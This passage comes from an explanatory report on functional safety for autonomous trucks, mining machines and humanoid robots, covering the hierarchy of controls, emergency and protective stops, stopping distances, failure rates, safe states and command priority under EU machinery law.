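*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, applies the hierarchy to driverless mining vehicles. It advises companies to plan for safety early, when they have the best chance of finding solutions high in the hierarchy. For example, it suggests building separate roads for light vehicles with drivers.

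The code also divides measures into primary controls, which prevent an incident, and contingency controls, which limit its effects. Primary controls include stopping work in bad weather, giving people another route, rerouting or slowing a truck, and restricting certain functions to authorised staff. This division is based on what a measure does and gives little indication of how dependable it is. A mine could rely on primary controls that are merely rules people may break, so it still needs the hierarchy to choose among possible controls.

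Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends several layers of protection, so that one can work when another fails. On a haul road, for example, a truck's collision-avoidance system might back up the separation of vehicles. The benefit depends on the layers failing for different reasons. Thick dust could block both a truck's sensors and a supervisor's camera view, causing both layers to fail together. The department also expects an autonomous mine to be at least as safe as a conventional one, even if the trucks lose contact with the control system. A mine could hardly meet that expectation if its only protection were a stop command sent by radio.

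In *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), the New South Wales Resources Regulator tells mines to assume that unintended contact between an autonomous machine and a person could be fatal, and that contact with a group could kill several people. It accepts no increase in the risk to workers, whatever the reason for automating. It also notes that people still enter the site after the drivers are removed, to inspect and repair machines and maintain the roads.

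The guideline describes how earlier kinds of automation shifted risk. Remote control took operators off loaders that falling rock could bury, but some operators then stood too close and were crushed by the machines they were controlling. A measure may thus count as elimination for the driver while creating a new hazard for someone else, so an assessor has to apply the hierarchy separately for each group of people.

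The regulator also asks mines to identify their critical controls, meaning those whose absence or failure would significantly increase the risk despite all the others, and to check them routinely. It finds them with a bowtie, a diagram with an unwanted event at the knot. Possible causes fan out to the left and possible consequences to the right, and the analyst places controls along each line. For collisions involving autonomous equipment, the NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) lists five critical controls:

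- the design of the mine's roads and vehicle areas
- separation of people from vehicles
- proximity detection and collision avoidance
- autonomous systems that are fit for purpose
- effective isolation of a machine from its energy sources, with a check that it has worked

The list does not include a supervisor watching the trucks. It does include some human action, since isolation normally requires a fitter to lock the machine off before starting work. But the fitter acts before the danger arises and has time to check the result, while a supervisor has only seconds to prevent an imminent collision and cannot try again.

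In a bowtie diagram for the warehouse, the knot would be "truck strikes person". Separate aisles and scanners would be on the left, and low speed would be on the right because it limits the injury. The emergency stop could appear on both sides, because a worker might press it to prevent a collision or to keep a truck from pushing against someone it has already pinned.

### Evidence that the higher levels work better

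*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of attempts to reduce workplace accidents. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially when they worked without anyone having to decide to use them. Across the controlled studies of these "passive" controls, the odds of injury were about a third of those in the comparison groups (pooled odds ratio 0.31, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.42). Studies that tracked injuries over time also suggested a reduction, but their pooled result was not statistically significant.

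Hospital needles are the clearest example. Two studies followed workplaces that introduced safer devices and removed the old ones, and needlestick injuries fell by 51 per cent in one and 80 per cent in the other. At a Texas hospital where staff could still use the old type, injuries fell by only 22 per cent. The comparison is rough because the workplaces differed, but it fits the theory behind the hierarchy, that removing a hazard protects people better than relying on them to avoid it.

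The evidence on training was weaker and more mixed. A programme of classes and coaching to prevent back injuries among 4,000 American postal workers had no significant effect. But nearly eight hours of driver training for Swedish telephone repair workers cut the odds of an accident by 40 per cent over two years. Dyreborg and colleagues conclude only that training is ineffective without other measures. The Swedish result suggests that practice on specific dangerous situations may help a warehouse supervisor more than a general safety course.

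The review supports the broad principle better than it supports the ranking of five levels. It counts elimination and substitution as engineering controls, so it cannot show that either works better than a barrier. It also includes surgeons' double gloves and firefighters' uniforms in that category, although most employers would call them protective equipment. The searches ended in July 2015, and many of the engineering studies come from hospitals. The nearest case to a robot is a tree-felling machine, operated by a driver, that replaced chainsaw work in West Virginia. Companies that adopted it had about a quarter of the odds of injury.

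### When the levels blur

Critics can object that the hierarchy was made for guards and fences and does not fit software. ISO's own standards give this objection some support. The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 (ISO, 2010) applies inherently safe design measures to control systems, which puts them in step 1, while the draft moves the requirements for control systems to step 2. A truck's control program could therefore move from step 1 to step 2 between editions even if its code stays the same.

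The terms become broader still when applied to machine learning. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), inherently safe design can mean choosing a model that people can interpret, or one based on causes rather than correlations, so that designers can exclude harmful patterns it may have learned from its training data. This may make a truck's camera system less likely to mistake a person for a shadow, but it is a much weaker guarantee than making the truck lighter or slower, which would reduce the harm when a mistake happens.

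A good approach is to classify software by the job it does and require evidence suited to that job. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) keeps the three steps of the hierarchy in order and applies functional safety standards such as IEC 61508 when a protective mechanism depends on electronics or software. Under those standards, the size of the risk sets a safety integrity level, which determines how rigorously engineers must build and test the mechanism.

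An assessor can assume that the program issues the worst possible command and check what would still prevent harm. If the route planner sends a truck towards a person at full speed, a motor that cannot exceed 1 m/s still limits the impact, and a scanner on an independent circuit still stops the truck. If no other measure would prevent harm, the planner is performing a safety function and needs the evidence required of one. That evidence is harder to produce for learned components, because engineers find it much harder to show how often a neural network will fail than how often a relay will.

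Conversely, classing a good measure as administrative can make it look weak. OHS Reps' *Do We Need a New Hierarchy of Controls for Psychosocial Hazards?*, from an Australian union site for safety representatives, describes a researcher who reclassified 79 measures for protecting paramedics and found that most of them redesigned the work itself. The article warns that employers may discount such measures if they file them under "administrative". Johnson's *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool* (2024) describes the five-level pyramid as only one version of a flexible idea.

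In the warehouse, for example, the company could program its traffic controller to hold every truck for ten minutes at each shift change, when the most people are on foot. This is nominally an administrative measure because it changes the timetable, but it protects people without relying on the supervisor or anyone else to notice anything.

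## How a stop works, how long it takes and how often it fails

A scanner triggers a protective stop and a person triggers an emergency stop, but on most robots both signals pass through the same safety logic to the same brakes. Each part of that route adds delay and can fail. A stop that works normally leaves a wheeled truck in a safe state, but a walking robot may fall over because the stop can cut the power it needs to balance.

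### From the button to the brakes

The example truck has a laser scanner that sweeps a beam across the area ahead many times a second and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. The maker programs a protective field, the area that must be clear while the truck moves. As long as the field is clear, the scanner sends a steady signal along two separate wires. If something enters the field, both signals stop. The emergency stop button works on the same principle, since pressing it forces apart two normally closed electrical contacts.

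In both cases, losing the signal stops the truck. A cut wire or a scanner without power has the same effect as a person in the truck's path, so many common faults stop the truck instead of leaving it unprotected.

The wires lead to the safety logic, which may be a simple relay or a safety PLC (programmable logic controller), an industrial computer that constantly checks itself for faults. If one wire carries a signal and the other doesn't, the logic treats the mismatch as a fault and stops the truck. This logic is separate from the computer that plans the route. *Built for the Real World*, by Agility Robotics, the maker of the humanoid robot Digit, explains that this separation means the safety PLC can step in if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision.

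The safety logic then acts on the motors and brakes. On trucks like these, springs press the brakes on and an electric current holds them off, so a power cut also applies them.

### Stop categories and safe torque off

IEC 60204-1, the international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power.

A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately. The truck's spring brakes clamp at once, and nothing regulates how sharply the truck slows. Few parts have to work for this stop to succeed, but a loaded truck may skid or throw off its pallet.

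In a category 1 stop, the power stays on while the motors slow the machine, and goes off once the machine is still. This is gentler on the load, but it depends on the motor drive slowing the machine when commanded. If the safety logic just cuts the power after a fixed 1.5 seconds, a truck with a faulty drive could travel 3 m at full speed before its spring brakes begin to act. A better design measures the truck's speed throughout the stop and cuts the power as soon as the truck fails to slow as expected.

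A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so the truck can wait for a worker to pass and then move off without delay. The European Union's regulation allows such a stop for operational reasons, provided the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. The safety logic must therefore check that the wheels are still and cut the power if they turn. IEC 60204-1 permits only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

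Many motor drives cut power to the motor with a function called safe torque off, which blocks the electrical pulses that turn the motor but leaves the drive connected to its supply. The motor can no longer produce torque, but it can coast, and the weight of a raised load can still turn it. The drive may still contain dangerous voltages, so a fitter who wants to open it must first isolate the truck from its battery and lock it off.

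### The rules for an emergency stop

Annex III of the regulation and ISO 13850, the international standard on emergency stops, both require a stop that is always available, latches (stays in force until someone releases it) and does not restart the machine on release. Pressing the button must therefore have the same result whether a fitter is driving the truck by hand or the truck is driving itself.

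The button typically locks down until someone twists it or pulls it out. Annex III forbids designs in which the button can lock down without triggering a stop, because a worker might see the pressed button and crawl under a truck that is still active. ISO 13850 requires a person to release the button at the device itself, so a supervisor at a desk cannot undo a stop that a worker made beside the truck.

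Most controls have to be outside the danger zone, but Annex III makes an exception for emergency stops. On the trucks, the buttons are best placed on the body, where someone pinned against a rack might reach one. Pressing it would stop the motors but leave the brakes clamped and the person trapped. Where necessary, Annex III therefore requires an emergency stop to trigger "safeguard movements" or let someone trigger them. For example, the truck might back away a few centimetres, or have a lever that releases its brakes so that colleagues can push it clear.

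The company must also decide which machines each button stops. Where machines work together, Annex III requires a stop to extend to related equipment if letting that equipment keep running may be dangerous. In a narrow aisle, for example, a button on one truck should also stop the truck behind it. If the button halted every truck in the building, each press would stop work throughout, and Herrmann blames this kind of disruption for people's reluctance to use emergency stops.

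### How far a truck travels before it stops

The stopping distance *d* is the distance covered before braking starts plus the distance covered while braking:

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*)

Here *v* is the truck's speed, *t* is the total delay before the brakes act and *a* is the deceleration. Suppose the truck is moving at 2 m/s, brakes at 1.5 m/s², and has a total delay of 0.3 seconds from the scanner, logic and brakes. The truck travels 0.6 m before braking and 1.33 m while braking, or about 1.9 m in all.

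Now suppose the stop depends on the remote supervisor. An alert takes 1.0 second to appear on her screen, she takes 2.5 seconds to understand it and press the button, and the order takes 0.3 seconds to reach the truck. The truck covers 7.6 m during this 3.8-second delay, and its total stopping distance is about 8.9 m. The real distance would be slightly longer, because this total leaves out the time the truck needs to apply its brakes.

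All these inputs are illustrative. People's measured response times vary a great deal, and a maker has to measure the delay and deceleration of the actual truck. But slightly better figures would not close a gap of 7 m. If a worker steps out 5 m ahead, the scanner stops the truck with 3 m to spare. Without the scanner, the truck would reach the worker after 2.5 seconds, one second before the supervisor pressed the button.

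The remote stop is therefore useless against a person who appears suddenly at close range. It can still deal with a danger that develops slowly or far ahead, such as a spill in an aisle that the truck will reach in a minute. Anyone who proposes a remote stop as protection against a particular hazard should have to show that the supervisor will learn of it while the truck is still more than 9 m away.

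A stop that comes too late to prevent contact can still reduce the injury. If a worker steps out only 1.5 m ahead, the scanner leaves the truck 0.9 m to brake. The truck then hits the worker at about 1.1 m/s, with about 650 joules of kinetic energy instead of 2,000.

The distance covered during the delay grows in proportion to speed, while the braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 1 m/s, the truck stops in about 0.6 m by itself and in 4.1 m when the supervisor stops it. At 3 m/s, the speed after the software upgrade in the earlier example, it needs 3.9 m to stop by itself, twice the original distance. The scanner's protective field would therefore have to be about twice as long, and a scanner that was adequate before might not have enough range.

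Stopping distance also depends on the floor. If water halves the deceleration, the truck needs 3.3 m to stop from 2 m/s, so a protective field that the maker set on a dry floor is too short. The maker should base the field on the worst permitted combination of load, slope, floor and brake wear. The formula also assumes that the worker stands still. ISO 13855, the standard on safe distances from hazards, uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. The truck takes about 1.6 seconds to stop, and a worker walking towards it at that speed would cover another 2.6 m in that time. The two therefore need to be about 4.5 m apart when the scanner detects her.

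### How often a stop fails

A dangerous failure leaves a safety function unable to work when someone needs it. For example, a scanner fails dangerously if it doesn't detect a person standing in the truck's path, but stopping the truck for no reason is only a nuisance.

ISO 13849-1, the main standard on the reliability of machine safety functions, grades functions by how often they fail in this way, using performance levels from a to e. The last column of the table applies each level's failure-rate band to a fleet of 200 trucks that each run 6,000 hours a year, or 1.2 million truck-hours in total.

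| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected in the fleet per year |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 12 to 120 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 to 12 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 to 3.6 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.12 to 1.2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.012 to 0.12 |

The maker chooses the required level by asking how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. A collision with a one-tonne truck could cause permanent injury, and people walk near the trucks all day. The standard's method therefore gives level d if they can usually step aside and level e if they can't. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering body IEEE, gives level d as the typical requirement for the highest-risk safety functions of industrial robots.

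The level applies to the whole stop function, from sensor to brakes. Suppose the scanner fails dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the safety logic 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ times, and the drive and brakes 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ times. Any one of these failures defeats the stop, so the rates add up to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, in the middle of level d. The label "level d safety controller" in a sales brochure covers only the safety logic, which has the lowest of the three failure rates.

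At that rate, a single truck would suffer a dangerous failure about once in 333 years. Across the fleet the expected number is

200 × 6,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.6 per year.

The chance of at least one such failure in a given year is about 45 per cent. Every couple of years, then, a company with 200 trucks should expect to have one that cannot stop for people, even though every truck meets the standard.

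The arithmetic applies to random failures, such as a worn contact or a broken component, and is little help in predicting design mistakes. A faulty software update, for example, could disable the protective field on all 200 trucks on the same morning. The standard therefore also requires measures against such mistakes in design, programming and testing, so a maker cannot reach level d through good components alone.

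### From a dangerous failure to an injury

A failed scanner leads to an injury only if a person is in the truck's path, doesn't get clear and isn't protected by anything else. These conditions reduce the risk less when the scanner has to act often. At a busy packing bench, a truck may need its scanner several times a day, so a pedestrian will probably be in its path within hours of an undetected failure. If nine out of ten people then step aside, the 0.6 failures a year would lead to 0.06 collisions a year, or one in about seventeen years. The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and the real proportion would be much lower in a narrow aisle or among people with their backs to the truck.

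Testing reduces how long a failure goes unnoticed, but only if the tests run much more often than the function has to act. A weekly inspection would hardly help with a scanner that has to work several times a day, so the scanner and safety logic must test themselves automatically and stop the truck when they find a fault. For one of its simpler designs, ISO 13849-1 requires such tests at least a hundred times as often as the function has to act, unless the test runs when the function is called on and still leaves time to stop.

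An emergency stop button is different because months may pass before anyone presses it. Suppose it too fails at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, through a fault that the automatic checks miss. After five years without a test, each button would have run for 30,000 hours and would have a 1.5 per cent chance of having failed. In a fleet of 200 trucks, about three would have an emergency stop that didn't work, and nobody would know which. If staff press every button once a month, the expected number of failed buttons in the fleet just before the next test is only 0.05. At a minute per truck, the tests take 40 hours of work a year.

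Annex III requires makers to design machines so that users can test the safety functions, where applicable, and to supply any special equipment and procedures needed for the tests. The best monthly test is to press the stop button while the truck is moving at a known speed in an empty aisle and measure how far it travels before stopping. This tests everything from the button to the wheels' grip on the floor, and it can reveal a worn brake that still holds the truck at rest but now takes 3 m to stop it.

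### Arms that hold loads

We have assumed so far that a truck without power is safe. A robot arm holding an engine block above a workbench is a harder case, because gravity still pulls on the arm and the block when the motors stop. Annex III requires that no moving part of a machine, and no piece it holds, fall or be ejected, and it repeats this requirement for power supply failures. Prather and Keller quote similar guidance from an ISO technical report on robot grippers: "loss of power does not lead to loss of load".

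To hold the load, each joint usually has a brake that springs apply when the current goes off, as on the truck. If safe torque off acts 0.1 seconds before the brake grips, a freely falling load drops about 5 cm and reaches 1 m/s, which is enough to crush a finger. In a category 1 stop, the motors can hold the load until the brake has closed.

The gripper needs its own way to hold a load without power. Springs can keep mechanical fingers closed, and a valve can preserve the vacuum in a suction cup for a while. But the gripper could then also keep hold of a trapped hand, so the designer must provide a way to open it manually without dropping the load on the rescuer.

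A robot arm bolted to the floor stays upright without power, so it is in a safe state once its brakes and gripper hold.

### Robots that fall

A two-legged robot has no such support. Prather and Keller point out that braking every joint and cutting the power, a conventional safe state for a fixed arm, does not necessarily make a humanoid safe. They write that engineers must generally assume a locked pose is unstable. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* adds that a category 0 stop leaves a walking humanoid unable to catch itself or lower itself under control, and may do more harm than the original hazard.

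The humanoids in Prather and Keller's market survey average 163 cm in height and 66 kg in weight. If a robot of that size toppled like a rigid, uniform rod, it would release about 530 joules, and its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. These figures are only a rough guide, because real robots bend as they fall and their weight isn't evenly spread. The area at risk extends at least the robot's height from its feet, and it is largest just after someone has pressed the stop button.

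By its third generation, Agility's robot Digit had only a remote emergency stop to provide functional safety. The company added an external safety controller, but when communication between the controller and the robot failed, the robot fell over. Stopping when the signal is lost protects people from the truck, but it created a new hazard with Digit. Agility then moved the safety PLC onto the robot and added a category 1 stop, so that Digit could come to a controlled halt before losing power. Agility said this still did not guarantee people's safety, and it kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

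A legged robot can aim for several different safe states:

- It can keep standing, which allows it to resume work quickly but requires working sensors, motors, software and battery for as long as it stands.
- It can sit or kneel and then switch off. This ends in a stable position, but the robot needs time, power and clear floor to get there.
- It can hang from an overhead tether that catches it. This works even if the controller fails, at the cost of most of its freedom to walk about.

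A good design would attempt a controlled descent when it can and keep people far enough away for when it can't. Annex III seems to allow this. It requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and a controlled descent could count as one of the safeguard movements the stop may trigger. The maker would then have to show that the descent is safe. Prather and Keller warn that a humanoid may have to recoil or swing parts of its body to keep its balance during a stop, which can create new hazards.

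Not all guidance takes account of this. Robotics and Automation News (2026) describes a humanoid standard that requires a robot to default to a safe state when it loses its connection or meets an unfamiliar situation. The article gives freezing in place and slowly lowering the arms as examples. Freezing is reasonable when the robot is standing on both feet, but could make it fall if it is in the middle of a stride.

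Speed limits don't solve the problem either. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that China's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, suggest a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. At that speed the average humanoid has about 8 joules of kinetic energy, so bumping into someone would usually do little harm. If it falls on that person, it releases more than sixty times as much energy. The same standards require the robot to update its estimate of its own posture at least 200 times a second and to recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. A controller interrupted for 0.3 seconds, the delay of the radio link in the truck example, would miss fifteen of those recalculations.

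### Why performance levels fit balance badly

A safety PLC can reach a performance level on a humanoid much as it can on a truck. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists a PLC on Digit whose safety functions meet level d. That rating describes how rarely the PLC will fail to trigger a controlled stop. Whether the robot then stays upright depends on its balance, and Prather and Keller found no standard test for balance.

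Prather and Keller argue that a humanoid's balance should be measured by how often it succeeds at a given behaviour in given conditions, not by failures per hour. Engineers can estimate how often a relay breaks, because it either works or has broken. But a humanoid with no broken parts can still fall because the floor is wet or someone has bumped into it mid-step. Developers of driverless cars already use the recommended approach for hazards that arise without any fault.

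Automation World's *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* applies the usual method to choose a performance level for a function that prevents falls. This helps in judging how serious a fall would be. But the maker would still have to prove that the balance controller achieves the chosen level, which is harder than choosing it.

Field experience can't yet provide that proof. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even with no dangerous failures in that time, a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of hours) would establish with 95 per cent confidence only that the dangerous failure rate was below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is within level a. Reaching the edge of level d would take 3 million hours without a dangerous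 failure. Measuring success per attempt is more practical, since 3,000 controlled stops in a row without a fall would support a success rate above 99.9 per cent, though only for the floors, loads and speeds tested.

The question has become more pressing because Agility wants to remove the barriers. In September 2026 it unveiled Digit 5, which uses artificial intelligence and new sensors to detect people nearby and can stop or sit to avoid a collision. Agility says it aims for the robot to work in the same space as people "at a safe distance". For a legged robot, that distance has to allow for the length of a fall as well as the stopping distance. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids remain less predictable than similar machines on wheels and pose a bigger risk to people near them.

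The emergency stop of another humanoid has become part of a lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Gruendel claims that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He says he warned them that the robots were powerful enough to "fracture a human skull", according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025). The law firm DDG's summary of the complaint lists a certified emergency-stop system among the things he recommended the company maintain.

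One party's allegations are not evidence that Figure's robots are unsafe. Certification would not fully establish that they are safe either, because a robot may still fall on the person who pressed the stop button even if a certifier has confirmed that the button reliably cuts the power.

### The standard for balancing robots

No published international safety standard yet covers industrial robots that have to balance. According to a proposal listed by BSI, the British standards body, the driverless truck standard (ISO 3691-4) excludes these robots, the industrial robot standard (ISO 10218) does not cover the risks of moving about, and the personal care robot standard (ISO 13482) does not cover industrial settings. Prather and Keller found one American standard, R15.08-1, whose scope could include legged robots, but its stability tests cover only payloads that are too heavy or too far from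 the base.

ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill the gap. It covers legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. A second part will cover integrating the robots into customers' systems.

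As of June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft and consultation had begun. Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that the project started in July 2025 and has a three-year timeline. That would put publication around mid-2028, after a wider vote. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. A European edition could eventually give makers a presumption of conformity if the European Commission cites it.

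周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that China's industry ministry opened a consultation in December 2026 on plans for nine mandatory humanoid standards, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety. These are proposals to write standards, so they do not yet set requirements for how a humanoid should stop.

The Machinery Regulation will start to apply well before ISO 25785-1 is likely to appear. Until the standard is published, a company that wants to sell a humanoid for European factories must argue directly from Annex III of the regulation, which requires machines to be stable enough to avoid "overturning, falling or uncontrolled movements". Prather and Keller argue that a robot that balances actively can reduce this hazard but not eliminate it. If a machine's shape does not make it stable enough, Annex III requires it to be anchored, which would defeat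 the purpose of a walking robot. The maker's best option is probably to argue that the state of the art allows nothing better, and to place a barrier further from the robot than the robot is tall.

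## Whose command the robot obeys, on site and over a remote link

A robot with excellent brakes can still hurt someone if it obeys the wrong order. Within a minute, one of the example trucks might receive a route from its own planner, an order from the supervisor to wait in a lay-by, a steering command from a fitter's handheld control and a signal from its scanner that someone is in the way. The maker must decide in advance which of these the truck obeys. European law sets some of these priorities and leaves the rest to the designer.

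### An order of priority

The following order of priority for the trucks is based on the clauses of Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation and a few design choices, since the annex has no single list of priorities.

| Rank | Command | Example | Law or design choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency stop | A packer presses the button on a truck | Law: no operating mode can override it |
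| 2 | Protective stop | The scanner detects a pedestrian | Law, except in special modes with substitute protection |
| 3 | Selected operating mode | A fitter turns the key to "manual" | Law: it overrides every other mode |
| 4 | Local operator | The fitter drives the truck with a handheld control | Design choice |
| 5 | Remote supervisor | She sends the truck to a lay-by | Implied by law, because she must be able to stop the truck or move it to safety |
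| 6 | Autonomous controller | The planner picks a route to a packing bench | Follows from the rest |

The ranking mainly settles conflicts between orders to move, because a stop order from anyone overrides them all. Under Annex III, using one control position must block the others, except for their stop controls. While the fitter drives a truck by hand, the supervisor cannot send it anywhere, but she can still stop it. The order of the first two ranks matters when a stop ends, because an emergency stop keeps the truck still even after a protective stop has cleared.

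Annex III does not specify whether the fitter or the supervisor should have control. The fitter, who is within reach of the truck and can see it without a camera or a delay, has the better claim. Giving the fitter control has little downside because the supervisor keeps her stop control.

The clause a maker should cite for a stop function depends on what the function stops. Annex III's section on stopping gives stop controls priority over start controls and sets the requirements for emergency stops. However, a later clause exempts a mobile machine's travelling function from that whole section and substitutes braking rules, some of which assume a driver. For a truck's driving wheels, the stronger basis is the general rule that nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command. The section on stopping still covers the truck's lifting deck.

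Software also has to cope with orders that arrive late. Suppose the supervisor pauses a truck, and a second later it receives a waypoint that the planner sent before the pause. *NavGPT-3* (2026), which describes control software for robots that navigate with AI models, solves this with numbered permissions. Only one operation at a time may hold permission to move, and the permission's version number goes up whenever the system revokes or replaces it. In simplified form, the robot checks four conditions, each worth 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not:

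*move* = *no stop in force* × *sender holds permission* × *version is current* × *preconditions met*

A single zero keeps the robot still, so the late waypoint, whose version number is out of date, has no effect. A final filter compares orders that pass these checks against fresh sensor data. On the trucks, the safety logic should store whether a stop is in force, because a fault in the planning computer cannot erase the record there.

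### A worker who could not stop the machine

Ranking whose commands a robot obeys does not help a person who has no way to send it one. On 27 May 2019, at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, a semi-autonomous bulldozer reversed into a manned excavator and pushed it 1.5 metres sideways. *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and manned excavator* (2019), the first official notice from the NSW Resources Regulator, gives the dozer's speed as about 7 km/h. The excavator operator tried to radio the control station, but his call did not get through because of the channel selection and other radio traffic, and he "had no other means to stop" the dozer. He was not injured.

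According to the NSW Resources Regulator's full investigation, *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), the dozer kept trying to reach its programmed position and hit the excavator several times. It stopped about 14 seconds after first contact, when its software detected that its tracks had been slipping for five seconds. A trainee, working with an experienced trainer, was running three dozers from a trailer and could have overridden any of them at any time. But just before the collision, the trainee had switched to another dozer to find out why it had stopped pushing.

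Neither the dozers nor the trainee could locate the excavator. It lacked the dozers' positioning system, and a damaged sensor had disabled the other tracking system on board. The bank of earth that should have separated the machines did not extend to where the excavator was working. The excavator operator thought all the dozers had moved to the other end of the site. The mine had identified collision avoidance as a possible measure in its risk assessment but had decided that it was not reasonably practicable.

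It installed such a system after the collision. A dozer that comes within 25 metres of the excavator's centre now sets off an alert, and at 20 metres it stops. At 7 km/h a dozer covers the five metres between those boundaries in about 2.6 seconds. A person has little time to react to the alert, so preventing a collision depends mainly on the automatic stop. Everyone who enters the area must also carry a portable device with which they can stop every semi-autonomous dozer within 400 metres, for any reason.

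The portable device puts the people most at risk first in the order of priority. However, a worker may leave it behind or be unable to reach it, and a flat battery could make it useless unless the dozers stop when they lose its signal. In its later guideline, the NSW Resources Regulator advises mines to consider stop systems, mode selection and communications when they assess the risks of autonomous machines.

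AI systems that cause physical harm often seem to lack a means of stopping them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to classify reported AI incidents and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 cases retained. Where a stop was possible but absent, what was missing was mostly the technical means in cases of physical harm, and someone with the authority to stop the system in other cases. The incidents come from a database of harms, so the study probably misses many cases in which a timely stop prevented harm.

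### Operating modes and hold-to-run controls

An operating mode determines which controls work and which protections apply. The example trucks have three modes: automatic for normal work, manual for moving a truck by hand, and maintenance for testing one with some protection switched off. Annex III requires a selector that people can lock in each position. Each position must be clearly marked and correspond to one mode. A maker may instead use another method, such as a code or badge, that limits certain functions to certain kinds of operator.

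The lock protects the fitter from other people. Once she has turned the key to "manual" and put it in her pocket, neither the planner nor the supervisor can drive the truck away. Before crawling underneath, she still has to isolate the truck from its battery.

In manual mode, the fitter uses a hold-to-run control, which moves the truck only while she presses it, so the truck stops if she trips or drops the control. Many handheld robot controls have a three-position switch that stops the machine both when the operator lets go and when she squeezes hard, because a frightened person may clench a fist. Annex III requires machines that a driver accompanies on foot to have a hold-to-run control and a speed that suits walking pace. The trucks' top speed of 2 m/s is too fast for walking pace, so manual mode needs a lower limit.

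Maintenance mode is the exception to the high rank of the protective stop. Suppose the fitter needs to test the drive with the scanner switched off, because a wall right in front of the truck would otherwise keep it from moving. The selector must then do four things at once:

- disable every other mode
- allow hazardous movements only through hold-to-run controls
- allow them only in conditions of reduced risk, such as very low speed, and prevent hazards from linked sequences of movements
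- prevent anyone from setting off a hazardous movement by acting on a sensor, for example by blocking the beam that tells the lifting deck a pallet has arrived

If the maker cannot meet all four, the selector must activate other measures that make the work area safe.

People also make mistakes about which mode a robot is in. To reduce this risk, *Hector UI*, a control interface for rescue robots, changes the colour scheme of the whole screen with the mode, for example from blue for autonomous to orange for remote driving (Fabian and von Stryk, 2023). The packers in the warehouse can't see the supervisor's screen, so the trucks would need a coloured lamp as well.

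In a fleet of identical machines, the operator may also command the wrong one. Annex III requires each remote control unit to identify clearly the machine it controls, and the machine to respond only to the intended units. If the supervisor mistakes truck 12 for truck 21, she stops a harmless truck and the dangerous one keeps moving. A second button that stops every truck in an area would let her act before she knows which one is at fault.

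### What the supervisor may see and order

The regulation defines the supervisory function as remote, "non permanent" surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and gives limited orders. When active, it must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating, where it is moving and whether it is safely positioned. It must also alert her to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require her to act. A map showing only the positions of twenty trucks would not meet this requirement if one truck's load had slipped and the supervisor could not tell.

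The function may only let the supervisor stop a truck, start it or move it to a safe position and safe state. It must allow these actions only when she can see the truck's working area, directly or on camera, and the truck's protective devices are working. Read literally, the condition applies to stopping as well as starting, so if the camera failed, the function would no longer let her stop the truck, just when she might need to. That can hardly be the purpose of the clause. A maker can avoid the problem by having the truck stop automatically whenever its scanner fails or the supervisor loses her view of it.

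The clause ends by requiring that the machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is inactive. The regulation does not define "active". On the weakest reading, the function is active whenever the software is running and connected, even if the supervisor is away. The strongest reading, that the supervisor must always be watching, conflicts with the word "non permanent". A sensible reading between the two is that a qualified person has signed in and can respond to an alert within a stated time. Whether that person can respond in time depends partly on how many trucks they are supervising.

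The Wilpinjong dozers had a partial check of this kind. After 12 passes without intervention, the operator had to reconnect to a dozer before it could continue in semi-autonomous mode. This shows that someone is at the desk from time to time, but it did not prevent the collision. Supervisors can also reconnect out of habit without looking at the screen, so a truck maker would do better to measure how quickly they respond to real alerts.

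### When the machine overrules a person

Annex III requires an autonomous mobile machine to perform its safety functions by itself, even when someone gives it orders through the supervisory function. The scanner's protective stop therefore overrides the supervisor's order to move.

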